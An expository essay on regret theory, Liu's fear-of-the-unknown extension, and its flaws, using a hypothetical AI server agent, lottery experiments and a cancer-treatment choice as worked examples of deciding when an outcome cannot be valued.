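# Regret theory, aversion to unknown outcomes, and how AI agents should weigh options whose consequences cannot be estimated

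## Expected utility, regret and the kinds of unknown consequence

Regret theory describes how people choose when they are unsure what will follow from their choice. The economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published it in 1982, and Bell (1982), in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, independently arrived at much the same theory. In expected utility theory, which is older and still standard, people value each option by itself and take the best one. In regret theory, they also consider what the rejected option would have brought. Someone who sells a house just before prices double feels worse than someone who never owned it, and people who foresee that feeling will give something up to avoid it. Liu (2021), in *Regret theory under fear of the unknown*, added a second feeling to the theory, the fear of consequences that nobody can describe.

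Suppose an AI agent, a program that pursues a task by taking actions on its own, looks after a company's servers, and one of them has slowed down. The agent can restart the machine, which takes customers offline for twenty minutes and costs about $2,000. Or it can change a setting while the machine runs, which fixes the fault for free. But an old program reads the same setting, and nobody at the company remembers what that program does, so nobody can estimate what the change might break.

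An agent that maximises expected utility needs a value for every outcome, and here one value is missing. Liu's extended theory was written for choices with this kind of gap, but it describes people, who have feelings, and the evidence for it comes from what students say they would pick. Before putting any formula from it into a machine, a designer needs to settle whether a theory of how people do choose can be used to decide how an agent should.

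### Predicting choices and recommending them

A theory can predict choices correctly even when those choices are mistakes. A teacher who knows that many pupils add fractions by adding the numerators and then the denominators can predict their answers accurately, but should not use that method to add fractions.

The founders of regret theory hoped it would both describe how people choose and guide how they should choose. Bell started from the fact that people's choices between uncertain sums of money do not fit expected utility, and suggested that money alone may not fully describe what they get. A person may also feel the pain of learning afterwards that another option would have paid more. If that pain is part of the outcome, giving up money to avoid it is not a mistake, and Bell thought that expected utility with regret included might become a more convincing guide to what people should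 do. This argument depends on the chooser actually feeling regret, so the case for weighing regret would need some other support for an agent that feels none.

Economists disagree about whether people should follow regret theory, according to *A Quantitative Measurement of Regret Theory* (Bleichrodt, Cillo and Diecidue, 2007). Loomes and Sugden are among its defenders, while others reject it because it allows intransitive preferences (A over B, B over C, but C over A). Bleichrodt and colleagues add that the theory has a use even if people shouldn't follow it. Advisers need to know what people value, and have to infer this from choices that regret has distorted. If they can measure regret, they can remove its effect, which is close to the opposite of building regret into an agent.

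### Expected utility on one gamble

The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is to the chooser. A chooser might face a choice between 3,000 for certain and a gamble that pays 4,000 with probability 0.8 and nothing with probability 0.2. If utility is simply money in thousands, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 0 = 3.2 and the sure sum has 3, so the chooser gambles. The choice can change if each further thousand adds less utility than the one before. If utility is the square root of money in thousands, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and the sure sum has about 1.73, so the chooser takes the sure sum. The shape of the utility function therefore represents dislike of risk, and the rest of the calculation stays the same.

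The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky put this choice to people in the 1970s, in Israeli pounds. In the figures that Liu reprints, 80% chose the sure 3,000 over a 0.8 chance of 4,000. Expected utility theory can explain that if the utility function u is curved enough. Kahneman and Tversky then cut both probabilities to a quarter, offering 4,000 with probability 0.2 or 3,000 with probability 0.25, and 65% chose the 4,000. No utility function fits both majorities, because dividing both probabilities by four also divides the difference between the options' expected utilities by four, which cannot change its sign. Economists call this pattern the common ratio effect, and it is one of several that regret theory accounts for.

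### How regret enters the sum

The 1982 theory starts from what Loomes and Sugden called choiceless utility, written u: the utility a person would get from an outcome that simply arrived, without any choosing. To this they added a term R for regret and its opposite, rejoicing. Suppose a person chooses option f and rejects option g, and the world turns out to be in state i, where f yields the outcome fᵢ and g would have yielded gᵢ. The person ends up with

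u(fᵢ) + R(u(fᵢ) − u(gᵢ)).

R rises with the difference inside it, and R(0) = 0. If f did better than g would have, rejoicing adds to the total. If f did worse, regret takes something away. Had the person chosen g instead, the total in the same state would be u(gᵢ) + R(u(gᵢ) − u(fᵢ)). Subtract this from the first total, write x for the utility difference u(fᵢ) − u(gᵢ), and the regret function Q remains:

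Q(x) = x + R(x) − R(−x).

The last step is to weight each state by its probability pᵢ and add up. The person finds f at least as good as g exactly when

Σ pᵢ Q(u(fᵢ) − u(gᵢ)) ≥ 0.

Q is symmetric, meaning Q(−x) = −Q(x), so an advantage for f in some state counts as much for f as an equal advantage for g would count against f.

If Q is a straight line, Q(x) = kx with k positive, then k drops out and the sum is the expected utility of f minus the expected utility of g. Expected utility is therefore a special case of regret theory, and it can describe the choices even of people who feel a good deal of regret. Suppose R(x) = 2x − 0.1x², which rises steadily as long as differences stay below 10. Falling short by 5 then subtracts 12.5, while coming out ahead by 5 adds only 7.5, so regret hurts considerably more than rejoicing pleases. Yet Q(x) is exactly 5x, so this person chooses between any two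 options in the same way as someone who feels no regret.

For choices to change, Q has to be convex for positive differences, so that one large difference counts for more than several small ones with the same total. Economists call a person with such a Q regret-averse. Bleichrodt and colleagues note that this means R bends downward, but less and less as its argument grows.

### A choice with Q(x) = x³

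The cube is convenient but exaggerates the weight of large differences, so that a difference of 3 counts 27 times as much as a difference of 1. It satisfies the conditions on Q because it is increasing, symmetric and convex for positive differences. Very close to zero, it is flatter than any Q built from an increasing R could be, but this doesn't matter for an illustration. Utility is still equal to money in thousands.

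In the first choice, measured in thousands, the gamble beats the sure 3,000 by 1 with probability 0.8 and falls short of it by 3 with probability 0.2. Cubing these differences and weighting them by probability gives 0.8 × 1³ − 0.2 × 3³ = −4.6. The regret-averse chooser therefore takes the sure money, although the gamble has the higher expected utility, because the possible regret of ending up with nothing when 3,000 was available outweighs the likely extra gain.

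The second choice has four states, on the assumption that separate draws settle the two gambles.

| State | Probability | Utility from the 4,000 gamble | Utility from the 3,000 gamble | Difference | Probability × cubed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pay | 0.05 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Only the 4,000 gamble pays | 0.15 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 9.60 |
| Only the 3,000 gamble pays | 0.20 | 0 | 3 | −3 | −5.40 |
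| Neither pays | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total is +4.25, so the chooser now picks the 4,000. A single Q, with linear utility, reproduces both of the majority choices that Kahneman and Tversky found.

The regret-averse choice depends on the two gambles being drawn separately. Suppose instead that a single spin of a wheel with a hundred numbers settles both, with 1 to 20 paying the 4,000 and 1 to 25 paying the 3,000. Each gamble has the same prizes and chances as before, but there is no longer a state in which only the 4,000 pays. The sum is now 0.20 × 1 − 0.05 × 27 = −1.15, which favours the 3,000. The change makes no difference to an expected-utility maximiser, but it reverses the regret-averse chooser's decision. Anyone applying the rule therefore has to know the odds of each option and also what the rejected option would have done in every state. An agent that acts once in a live system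 seldom gets to see what the rejected option would have done.

A regret-averse agent avoids whichever option could leave it furthest behind the other, and this is sometimes the safe option, so regret aversion is not the same as caution. Kahneman and Tversky offered people a choice between a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning 5,000 and a sure 5, and 72% chose the gamble. When the sums were losses, 83% preferred a sure loss of 5 to a one-in-a-thousand risk of losing 5,000. The cubed rule predicts both choices. The options differ by 4,995 in one state in a thousand and by 5 in the rest, and after cubing, the rare large difference far outweighs the common small ones. Someone who follows the rule would therefore buy both lottery tickets and insurance.

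For twenty-five years economists mostly assumed that people's Q is convex and tested the predictions that followed. But Starmer and Sugden found in 1993 that a substantial part of the support for the theory could come from people giving an event more weight when the experimenter describes it as two sub-events. Bleichrodt and colleagues therefore measured Q directly in 82 students in Rotterdam, using pairs of options that ruled out this effect.

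Their method has two stages. They first looked for sums of money that lie equal steps apart in utility. Starting from €200, they varied a sum x₁ until the student was indifferent between an option that paid €200 with probability one third and €100 otherwise, and one that paid x₁ with probability one third and €40 otherwise. They then replaced the €200 with x₁ to find x₂, and so on. Because the €100 and €40 stay the same, Q of the first step must equal Q of the second, and because Q is increasing, the two steps must be equal in utility, whatever the shape of Q. For the median student, the first step led from €200 to €390 and the fifth ended at €1,220, so utility was close to linear in money over this range.

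Once they had equal steps, the researchers measured how much more a two-step difference counts than a one-step difference. They looked for the highest probability p of falling two steps behind that a student would accept in return for being one step ahead the rest of the time. If Q is a straight line, p is one third. If two steps count for more than twice as much as one, p is lower, and under the cube it would be one ninth. Q was predominantly convex, both for most individuals and in the aggregate. Some responses fitted neither regret nor utility, which the researchers attributed to rules of thumb and to people judging outcomes against a reference point. The central assumption therefore has decent support as a description of how students choose between sums of a few hundred euros when they know all the sums and probabilities.

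### Five kinds of ignorance

The 2012 paper *How is non-knowledge represented in economic theory?* sorts the economics literature into work on risk, ambiguity and unawareness. The server problem calls for two more categories, because the difficulty there is in valuing an outcome and only partly in estimating its probability. *Information Gaps for Risk and Ambiguity* (Golman, Gurney and Loewenstein, 2021) offers a useful way to tell all five apart, which is to describe uncertainty by the questions a person cannot answer. It defines an information gap as a question that someone is aware of without knowing which of the possible answers is true.

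Under risk, an agent knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities, but not which outcome will occur. For example, it may have records of ten thousand earlier restarts, 2% of which ran an hour over. It cannot tell whether this restart will run over, but it can easily apply expected utility.

Under ambiguity, the possible outcomes are known but their probabilities are not. For example, a supplier's note lists two possible results of an update, success or an automatic return to the old version, but nobody has recorded how often each happens. Golman and colleagues treat a person who cannot give any odds at all as an extreme case, since people make rough probability judgements all the time. They use ambiguity to mean being unsure of one's odds, so someone can have rough odds and still face ambiguity.

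An outcome can also be known only within a range. For example, an agent might know that an action damages a stored index one time in ten, and that the repair costs between $500 and $5,000. In *The Effects of Imprecise Probabilities and Outcomes in Evaluating Investment Options*, Du and Budescu (2005) had participants judge investments in which the probabilities, the outcomes or both were imprecise, for gains and for losses, sometimes by naming a price and sometimes by choosing. The same people's attitudes to this vagueness reversed in three distinct patterns, depending on how the task was set up. Two earlier studies by Budescu and colleagues, summarised in *Valuation of Vague Prospects with Mixed Outcomes*, found more regular attitudes. People cared more about precise outcomes than about precise probabilities, and they liked vagueness in gains but avoided it in losses.

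A strict Bayesian, who attaches a probability to everything uncertain, would say that a range is just another form of ambiguity. *An experiment on outcome uncertainty* (Albarrán, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard argument. An even chance of X or nothing, where X is $5 with probability q and $10 otherwise, is equivalent to an ordinary lottery over $0, $5 and $10, with chances of one half, q/2 and (1 − q)/2. Uncertainty about the sum therefore becomes uncertainty about the probabilities, which becomes plain risk once the chooser settles on a q.

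In an experiment with 279 students in Alicante, Albarrán and colleagues found that participants valued lotteries more when they knew less about the prizes. Each lottery had known chances over four prizes: nothing, €15 and two sums in between. One group knew the middle prizes, a second knew only the random process used to pick them, and a third knew only their order and that they were whole numbers from 1 to 14. On average, students treated a lottery as equal to a sure sum of about €6.50 in the first group, €7.10 in the second and €7.60 in the third. This fits the preference for vague gains in the earlier studies, but the lotteries offered only small gains, so the result is weak evidence about harm.

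Some choices in the same experiment were consistent with a shortcut that a designer could easily build into an agent by accident, which is to replace the uncertain prize with a single best guess and then calculate as if the guess were a fact. This gives the correct answer when utility is linear but not when it is curved. For example, if a prize is equally likely to be 1 or 9 and utility is the square root, the best guess of 5 gives a utility of about 2.24, while the correct average of the two utilities is 2. The abstract reports that 40% of choices fitted the shortcut, but the interval around that estimate includes both 0% and 100%. The experiment therefore suggests that people may use the shortcut but doesn't establish how often.

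### When the outcome has no description

In Liu's problems, a typical option pays 4,000 with probability 0.8 and "unknown" with probability 0.2, so the chooser knows how likely the second consequence is but not what it is. The server agent would be in this position if it knew from its records that the old program reads the setting on 3% of days, but not what the program then does. It would still have a question to ask, but no list of possible answers to average over.

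Whatever the old program does, the damage surely lies between nothing and, say, $10 million. An agent could work with the limits in the index example, but these are too far apart to help it choose. A 3% chance of a loss within them has an expected cost between $0 and $300,000, and the restart costs $2,000. Changing the setting is the better choice only if the average damage is below about $67,000. Whether it is depends on how the probability is spread within the range, which nobody knows.

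In cases of unawareness, the question has not even come up. Neither the agent nor anyone at the company knows that the old program exists. There is no gap in the sense of Golman and colleagues, because nobody is aware of anything to be unsure about. A chooser who is unaware of a possibility cannot take it into account.

A chooser can, however, know that their list of possible consequences may be incomplete. *Lost in objective translation* (Vierø, 2022) gives the example of a person deciding whether to get vaccinated, who knows of two consequences, staying healthy and falling sick, and adds a third, "none of the above". Two actions with three possible consequences each make nine states of the world, and the person can fully describe only four of them. If the person thinks an unknown side effect could be either good or bad, the third entry splits in two, which makes four consequences and sixteen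 states. People also expect different surprises from different actions. In another of Vierø's examples, someone may expect the unknown consequences of using artificial intelligence to be pleasant in radiology and unpleasant in warfare.

When people say that an AI agent's action has an unquantified downside, they could mean any of these kinds except risk. If they can list the harms but not the odds, it is ambiguity. If they can put useful bounds on the harm, it is a range. The remaining cases usually seem to be awareness of unawareness, in which the agent or its designer suspects that the action could do something not on the list, but can't say what that would be or how often it would happen. This is a judgement based on how such cases arise, and nobody seems to have counted them. One reason to expect it is that knowing how often an event happens requires records, and people rarely keep records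 of a kind of event they can't describe. The 3% in the server story was available only because the agent could count the old program's runs without understanding what any of them did.

Liu's case, an unknown outcome with a known probability, is therefore probably the exception for agents. In *Awareness of unawareness*, Karni and Vierø (2017) model a chooser who has a belief about how likely an action is to reveal a consequence nobody has yet imagined. An agent that uses such a belief in place of a count can assign a probability to "none of the above", which gives the problem the form Liu assumes. But that probability is a guess, and any recommendation that is sensitive to it will be about as good as the guess.

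### Anticipated regret and performance regret

In regret theory, regret is a feeling that a person expects to have and weighs before acting. Machine-learning researchers use the same word for a score. Suppose a program picks one of three headlines for each of a thousand visitors and gets 52 clicks in all, and suppose that the best single headline, shown to everyone, would have got 60. The program's regret is 8. More generally, performance regret is the amount by which a policy did worse than the best policy in some comparison class, and a policy is just a rule for what to do in each situation. No emotion comes into it. (The decision rule called minimax regret, which picks the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best available one is smallest, involves no emotion either.)

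Anticipated regret compares an option with the rejected one state by state, and a convex Q gives large gaps disproportionate weight. Performance regret adds up plain differences, so eight shortfalls of one click are exactly as bad as one shortfall of eight. If shortfalls were cubed, the single large one would be 64 times as bad as the eight small ones together. In the headline case, as long as the program's choices do not change what the best headline would have earned, minimising expected performance regret is the same as maximising expected clicks. Such a program maximises an expected total, like any expected-utility agent, and may have no aversion to regret in the sense of Loomes, Sugden and Bell.

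A proof that a learning algorithm has low regret therefore doesn't support regret theory, and an experiment on students' regret has no bearing on the algorithm. The score also doesn't help with the old program on the server, because computing it requires a value for what changing the setting did and another for what the restart would have done, and nobody has the first value.

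## Adding fear of the unknown to regret theory

The 1982 version of regret theory doesn't solve the server agent's problem either. To compare two options in a given state, a chooser subtracts one utility from the other, which is impossible if one of the outcomes is unknown. Liu avoids this problem by assuming that the unknown outcome counts as zero and that its mere possibility lowers the value of every other outcome the same option might bring.

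The second assumption comes from psychology. Liu cites *Into the unknown* (2016), a review of models of emotion and anxiety, which points to mounting evidence that fear of the unknown is a core part of anxiety and related disorders. That is a good reason to expect this fear to have some effect on people's choices, but it doesn't show how large the effect is or which utilities it should change. Liu relies on plausible assumptions for those parts of the model.

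### From probabilities to a choice

If an option has several unknown consequences, Liu pools the states in which they occur into one and adds their probabilities to get p_u, the probability that the option has an unknown consequence. Two unknown side effects with a 5% chance each therefore count the same as one with a 10% chance, as long as they can't both happen.

The fear function v then turns p_u into a number between 0 and 1. It falls continuously from v(0) = 1, when the unknown has no chance of occurring and the person is relaxed, to v(1) = 0, when everything about the option is unknown and fear is greatest. Liu at first allows a different fear function for each state but later uses the same one for all states. In the simplest example, v(p_u) = 1 − p_u, so a 10% chance of something unknown reduces the utility of every known outcome by 10%.

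If u(x) is the ordinary utility of a known outcome x, its fear-adjusted utility is

ū(x) = v(p_u) · u(x),

and for the unknown outcome ū = 0. Each option has its own p_u, so the discount can differ between the two options under comparison. The last step is the old rule with the adjusted utilities in place of the ordinary ones. The person finds f at least as good as g exactly when

Ψ = Σ pᵢ Q(ū(fᵢ) − ū(gᵢ)) ≥ 0.

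When neither option has an unknown outcome, v is 1 and the rule reduces to the 1982 version. When both options are wholly unknown, every difference is zero, so the person is indifferent.

The discount applies even in states where nothing unknown happens. Suppose a coin toss pays €100 on heads and something unknown on tails. If the coin lands heads, the €100 still counts for less than €100 from an ordinary bet, because the coin could have landed tails. Expected utility theory has no such effect, because the utility of an outcome doesn't depend on what else the option might have led to. In regret theory, utility also depends on what the rejected option would have paid in the same state, but not on the chosen option's other possible outcomes.

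If Q is linear, regret doesn't affect the choice, and the model gives each option a single score equal to v(p_u) times the probability-weighted sum of its known utilities. For an option that pays x with probability p and is otherwise unknown, the simplest fear function makes this score p × p × u(x), so the probability of winning counts twice. If utility equals the amount of money, a 50% chance of 1,000 with the other outcome unknown is then worth 250 instead of 500.

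### Surgery or radiotherapy

In *Regret theory*, Liu applies the model to a patient with stage T3 cancer of the larynx that has not spread, an example adapted from Diecidue and Somasundaram (2017). With surgery, the patient loses their voice and has to use an artificial one. Radiotherapy preserves the voice, but the cancer is more likely to return than after surgery, and if it does, the patient has less than three years to live.

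Real patients face this hard choice. In *Speech and survival*, an earlier study of the same two treatments, researchers interviewed 37 healthy volunteers (12 firefighters and 25 managers and executives). Using expected utility, they estimated that about 20% would choose radiation to keep their voices.

Liu's patient has utilities from 0 for immediate death to 1 for full health. Living with a normal voice is worth 0.7, and with an artificial voice 0.5. If the cancer returns, the values fall to 0.28 and 0.27. Surgery prevents recurrence with probability 0.6 and radiotherapy with probability 0.3. The expected utilities are almost equal, at 0.408 for surgery and 0.406 for radiotherapy.

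The patient is regret-averse, with Q(x) = x³. If we assume that the two treatments succeed or fail independently, there are four states.

| Cancer returns after | Probability | Surgery | Radiotherapy | Difference | Probability × cubed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither treatment | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.70 | −0.20 | −0.00144 |
| Radiotherapy only | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.00447 |
| Surgery only | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.70 | −0.43 | −0.00954 |
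| Both treatments | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.28 | −0.01 | 0.00000 |

The total is −0.0065, so the patient chooses radiotherapy. Most of this total comes from the third row, in which surgery fails and radiotherapy would have worked. Diecidue and Somasundaram's version has no such row. It has three states: both treatments work (probability 0.3), only surgery works (0.3), and neither works (0.4). With the same cube, the total is then about +0.0008, which favours surgery. Liu attributes the disagreement to the choice of states. This is the same problem as in the example of the wheel with a hundred numbers. The patient's decision depends on whether the two treatments would fail in the same people, which is difficult to find out because each patient usually gets one treatment first.

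If surgery also has a 10% chance of some unknown consequence, Liu takes the 10% equally from the two known outcomes, so their probabilities fall to 0.55 and 0.35. With v(p_u) = 1 − p_u, the outcomes' utilities shrink to 0.45 and 0.243. The total becomes −0.0225, and the patient prefers radiotherapy by a wider margin than before.

The reversal occurs when radiotherapy has the unknown consequence. Its known outcomes now have probabilities of 0.25 and 0.65, and utilities of 0.63 and 0.252.

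| Outcome of surgery | Outcome of radiotherapy | Probability | Difference in adjusted utility | Probability × cubed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recurrence | No recurrence | 0.15 | −0.130 | −0.00033 |
| No recurrence | Recurrence | 0.39 | 0.248 | 0.00595 |
| Recurrence | No recurrence | 0.10 | −0.360 | −0.00467 |
| Recurrence | Recurrence | 0.26 | 0.018 | 0.00000 |
| No recurrence | Unknown | 0.06 | 0.500 | 0.00750 |
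| Recurrence | Unknown | 0.04 | 0.270 | 0.00079 |

The total is now +0.0092, and the patient switches to surgery. If both treatments have a 10% chance of an unknown consequence, the total is −0.0049 and the patient goes back to radiotherapy.

### What causes the reversal

The model has three parts: the regret function Q, the fear function v and the zero for the unknown outcome. They are easy to test separately.

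Setting v to 1 throughout removes the fear function. With a 10% unknown in radiotherapy, the total for the cancer patient is then +0.0033, so the patient still switches to surgery. Valuing the unknown outcome at zero is enough to cause the switch, because it moves a tenth of the probability from outcomes worth at least 0.28 to one worth the same as immediate death on this patient's scale. The zero value accounts for a little over three fifths of the whole shift from −0.0065 to +0.0092, and the fear function accounts for the rest.

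Regret matters in this example because it initially puts radiotherapy ahead. Without regret (a linear Q), surgery leads by 0.408 to 0.406, and making radiotherapy riskier can only increase that lead. But a patient without regret still switches from surgery to radiotherapy if surgery has a 10% unknown, which cuts its expected utility to about 0.37 even with no fear function.

A pair of gambles from Liu's survey is a cleaner test. The first pays 2,500 with probability 0.33, the second pays 2,400 with probability 0.34, and both pay nothing otherwise. When Liu replaces "nothing" in the first gamble with "unknown", the majority choice among the students moves from the first gamble to the second. Assigning zero to the unknown outcome can't explain the change, because the outcome it replaces was already worth zero and only v is different.

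If utility is money and Q is linear, there is no regret effect. The gambles are worth 0.33 × 2,500 = 825 and 0.34 × 2,400 = 816, so the chooser takes the first. Once the unknown is added, the first gamble is worth 825 × v(0.67), which is less than 816 if v(0.67) is below about 0.989. A fear function that takes just over 1% off the prize is therefore enough to reverse the choice. The simplest fear function takes off 67%, and the first gamble would have to pay roughly 7,500 to compensate.

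Fear of the unknown is enough to produce this reversal without regret, and adding regret aversion makes the reversal slightly harder to get. The cubed Q gives extra weight to the first gamble's larger prize, which increases that gamble's initial lead, so v has to fall below about 0.974 before the chooser switches.

Liu's Proposition 3.2, a general result on reversals, compares two options. Option f pays f₁ with probability λp, and option g pays a smaller prize g₁ with probability p. Because λ is less than 1, f pays more but less often. Liu considers a person who prefers f when the alternative to each prize is nothing. If f's alternative is instead unknown, and fear lowers the value of the larger prize so much that v(p_u)u(f₁) is less than u(g₁), the person prefers g when p is small enough.

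As p approaches zero in the proof, the unknown takes up nearly all of option f, so v approaches zero and f₁ contributes little to the sum. The sum is then close to −p Q(u(g₁)), the weight of g's prize, which is negative. The proof works for any increasing Q with Q(0) = 0, including a straight line.

The second half of the proposition covers losses. The fear function shrinks a loss just as it shrinks a gain, which has the odd effect of making an option look better when its outcome might be unknown. Suppose the server agent can restart the machine for $2,000 or repair it for $2,500. It chooses the restart. Now suppose the repair costs $2,500 with probability 0.8 and has an unknown outcome with probability 0.2. The adjusted cost of the repair is 0.8 × 2,500 = 2,000 if the known outcome occurs, the same as the restart, and zero if the unknown one does. The agent therefore switches to the repair,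 whatever the shape of Q.

Liu accepts this implication and describes some of the survey answers about losses as a liking for the unknown. Liu also derives a rule for the case where utility is money and v is the simplest fear function: replacing every gain with an equal loss should reverse the preference. As an example, Liu cites a pair of survey answers in which most students rejected a risky gain and accepted the matching risky loss.

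### Proposition 3.1

Liu's other main result, Proposition 3.1, has a more serious problem. It is meant to extend the common ratio effect, in which people prefer a sure 3,000 to a likely 4,000 but choose the 4,000 when both are unlikely. As in Proposition 3.2, f pays f₁ with probability λp and is otherwise unknown, while g pays g₁ with probability p and is otherwise worth nothing. Liu again requires that v(p_u)u(f₁) be less than u(g₁). The proposition states that if the person is indifferent at some probability p̄, they prefer f when p is above p̄ and g when p is below it.

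The problem is with the condition. After the fear adjustment, f pays less than g, pays less often, and has no compensating advantage, so nobody who follows Liu's rule could be indifferent between the two.

To see this in the formula, write a for the shrunken prize v(p_u)u(f₁) and b for u(g₁). The draws are separate, so both options pay with probability λp², only f pays with probability λp(1 − p), and only g pays with probability p(1 − λp). When neither pays, the difference is zero. The sum is therefore

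Ψ = λp² Q(a − b) + λp(1 − p) Q(a) − p(1 − λp) Q(b).

Liu's condition is that 0 < a < b, which makes the first term negative. The third term outweighs the second because Q(b) is larger than Q(a) and is multiplied by a larger probability, since p(1 − λp) exceeds λp(1 − p) by p(1 − λ), which is positive. Ψ is therefore negative whenever 0 < p ≤ 1. The argument requires only that Q is increasing and Q(0) = 0.

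A numerical example gives the same answer. With the cubed Q, λ = 0.8, b = 3 and the shrunken prize held fixed at a = 2.8 for simplicity, Ψ is about −5.41 at p = 1, −3.71 at p = 0.5 and −2.11 at p = 0.25.

Liu's proof correctly shows that Ψ/p increases with p. If Ψ/p ever reached zero, it would be positive for all larger p, and the proposition would follow. But p cannot exceed 1, and at p = 1, Ψ equals λQ(a − b) − (1 − λ)Q(b), which is still negative.

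Part of the idea can be saved. The probability of the unknown is 1 − λp, so v rises with p, and Liu's condition may hold at low values of p and fail at higher ones, where an indifference point can exist. With a linear Q, for example, the person is indifferent when λ v(p_u) u(f₁) equals u(g₁), and prefers f above that point because a larger p makes the unknown less likely. With a regret-averse Q, a larger p reduces fear, which favours f, but it also brings in the ordinary common ratio effect, which favours g. Which effect is stronger depends on the exact shapes of v and Q.

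The proposition also doesn't match the two survey answers Liu uses to illustrate it. Most students preferred a sure 3,000 to a 0.8 chance of 4,000 with an unknown alternative (p = 1). Most also preferred a 0.2 chance of 4,000, again with an unknown alternative, to a 0.25 chance of 3,000 (p = 0.25). Under the proposition, the first answer would put p̄ above 1 and the second would put it below 0.25. Liu concludes that p̄ lies between 0.2 and 0.25, but the 0.2 is the value of p_u in the first choice, and the proposition requires a value of p.

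The second of those answers limits what the fear function can be. Since Ψ is negative whenever a is smaller than b, a person can choose the 4,000 only if v(0.8) × u(4,000) is greater than u(3,000). If utility is money, v(0.8) has to be above 0.75. Liu graphs four sample fear functions, and their highest value at 0.8 is 0.36. A fear function that fits this answer would have to stay close to 1 until the unknown was almost certain and then drop steeply.

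### Axioms that already contain the fear function

Nobody can observe a utility function or a regret function directly. Economists therefore look for axioms, which are conditions on choices that an experimenter could check. They then prove that a person whose choices satisfy the axioms behaves as if they had such functions. *An axiomatic foundation for regret theory* (Sugden, 1993) provides a set of these axioms. For choices between two acts, they resemble the axioms from which the statistician Leonard Savage derived expected utility, but do not require preferences to be transitive.

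Diecidue and Somasundaram also found that regret theory gives up only transitivity. Four of the five conditions in their theorem are as follows. The person can compare any two options (completeness). Small changes in outcomes don't cause sudden jumps in preference (continuity). The person prefers an option that pays at least as much as another in every state and more in some state that could occur (strong monotonicity). A weak form of transitivity also holds. If f beats g in this state-by-state way and the person finds g at least as good as h, then the person prefers f to h. The same is true if the person finds f at least as good as g and g beats h state by state.

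The fifth condition, trade-off consistency, is the most important. Suppose a person is indifferent between two options when one pays α and the other β in some state, and remains indifferent when γ and δ replace α and β and everything else stays the same. The gap between γ and δ then counts for as much as the gap between α and β. The condition requires the two gaps to count equally everywhere, so wherever α against β produces indifference in that state, γ against δ should as well. This allows an experimenter to measure equal steps of utility from choices, as Bleichrodt and colleagues did with the Rotterdam students.

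Liu keeps the five conditions but rewrites the comparisons in terms of fear-adjusted utility. Strong monotonicity now means that a person prefers f if ū is at least as high in every state and higher in one. An experimenter can test the original condition by offering somebody more money, but testing Liu's version requires first knowing v, which determines how much the person's fear reduces the utility of each outcome. But v is the new part of the theory, which the axioms ought to justify. They give someone who doubts that fear multiplies utilities in this way no reason to change their mind. Bleichrodt and colleagues estimated u and Q without assuming a shape for either, whereas Liu assumes v without measuring it.

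The theorem is also false as stated, because a person who follows Liu's rule can violate trade-off consistency. A coin toss shows this when utility equals money and v(p_u) = 1 − p_u.

Option f pays 4 on heads and something unknown on tails. Option g pays 2 on heads and nothing on tails. Since p_u is one half for f, its prize of 4 counts as 2, and the person is indifferent. If the prizes on heads rise to 6 and 3, the 6 counts as 3, and the person is still indifferent. By the axiom, 6 against 3 should be able to replace 4 against 2 in any other comparison.

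Suppose two options have no unknown outcomes. The first pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails, and the second pays 2 either way. The first is ahead by 2 on heads and behind by 2 on tails, so the person is indifferent under any symmetric Q. If the heads payoffs change to 6 for the first option and 3 for the second, the first is ahead by 3 on heads but still behind by only 2 on tails. The person now prefers the first option, which contradicts the axiom.

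Liu's proof fails here because it treats ū(4) as a single number, but the same 4 counts as 2 in an option that is half unknown and as 4 in one that is fully known. The argument holds if all the options have the same p_u. But then v multiplies every utility by the same factor, which cancels out of the choice for a linear or cubed Q. For those two functions, the axioms are guaranteed to hold only when fear doesn't affect the person's choice.

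Liu makes a smaller mistake in the proof of the weak form of transitivity, using an inequality that fails when one of the differences is negative. The conclusion still holds because it follows directly from Q being increasing.

### What the chooser has to know

Anyone using the model needs a fairly accurate value for p_u. In the cancer example with the cubed Q, the patient prefers radiotherapy until its unknown consequence becomes likely enough, then switches to surgery. Liu notes that each fear function has its own switching point. Solving for where Ψ equals zero gives the following values.

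| Fear function | Value of v at p_u = 0.1 | Probability of the unknown at which the patient switches |
|---|---|---|
| None (v = 1) | 1.00 | 6.6% |
| 1 − p_u² | 0.99 | 6.4% |
| 1 − p_u | 0.90 | 3.9% |
| 1 − √p_u | 0.68 | 0.7% |

All three fear functions in the table are among Liu's samples, and the theory gives no reason to prefer one over another. If a doctor thinks the chance of an unknown consequence is about 2%, the last function leads to surgery and the other two to radiotherapy. The server agent would have the same difficulty. It can get a p_u of 3% from its records, but it has no way to choose v.

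The model also covers only choices between two options, and Liu leaves larger sets to future research. Sugden had already extended regret theory's axioms to any number of options. Moving beyond two options isn't trivial, because a regret-averse chooser can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

This difficulty comes entirely from Q. With a linear Q, every option has its own score, so an agent can rank ten options as easily as two. The agent also no longer needs to know what the rejected option would have done in each state. A designer who wanted an agent to avoid unknown outcomes in the way Liu describes could therefore drop regret and still get the reversal. The result would be an expected-utility agent that gives unknown outcomes a value of zero and multiplies each option's total by v(p_u).

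## Preference reversal: what the experiments show

The fear function is meant to explain the answers to one survey. Liu gave 109 undergraduates at Guangxi University in China ten hypothetical choices between two options. The sums came from Kahneman and Tversky's questions, with yuan in place of Israeli pounds. They were large for the students, whose living costs were typically about 1,500 yuan a month. Liu then asked the same students the questions again, with "unknown" in place of "nothing" in one or both options. Three of these questions had two versions, one with the unknown in the first option and one with it in the second, so there are thirteen comparisons.

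When the outcomes were known, the majority of students chose the same option as the majority of Kahneman and Tversky's participants on all ten questions, but usually by a smaller margin. For example, 82% of the earlier participants preferred a sure 2,400 to a slightly risky gamble with a higher average payoff, but only 52% of the students did.

The main reversal was in the choice between a 33% chance of 2,500 and a 34% chance of 2,400. When the outcomes were known, 67% of the students chose the first option, but when the first option's alternative was unknown, 55% chose the second.

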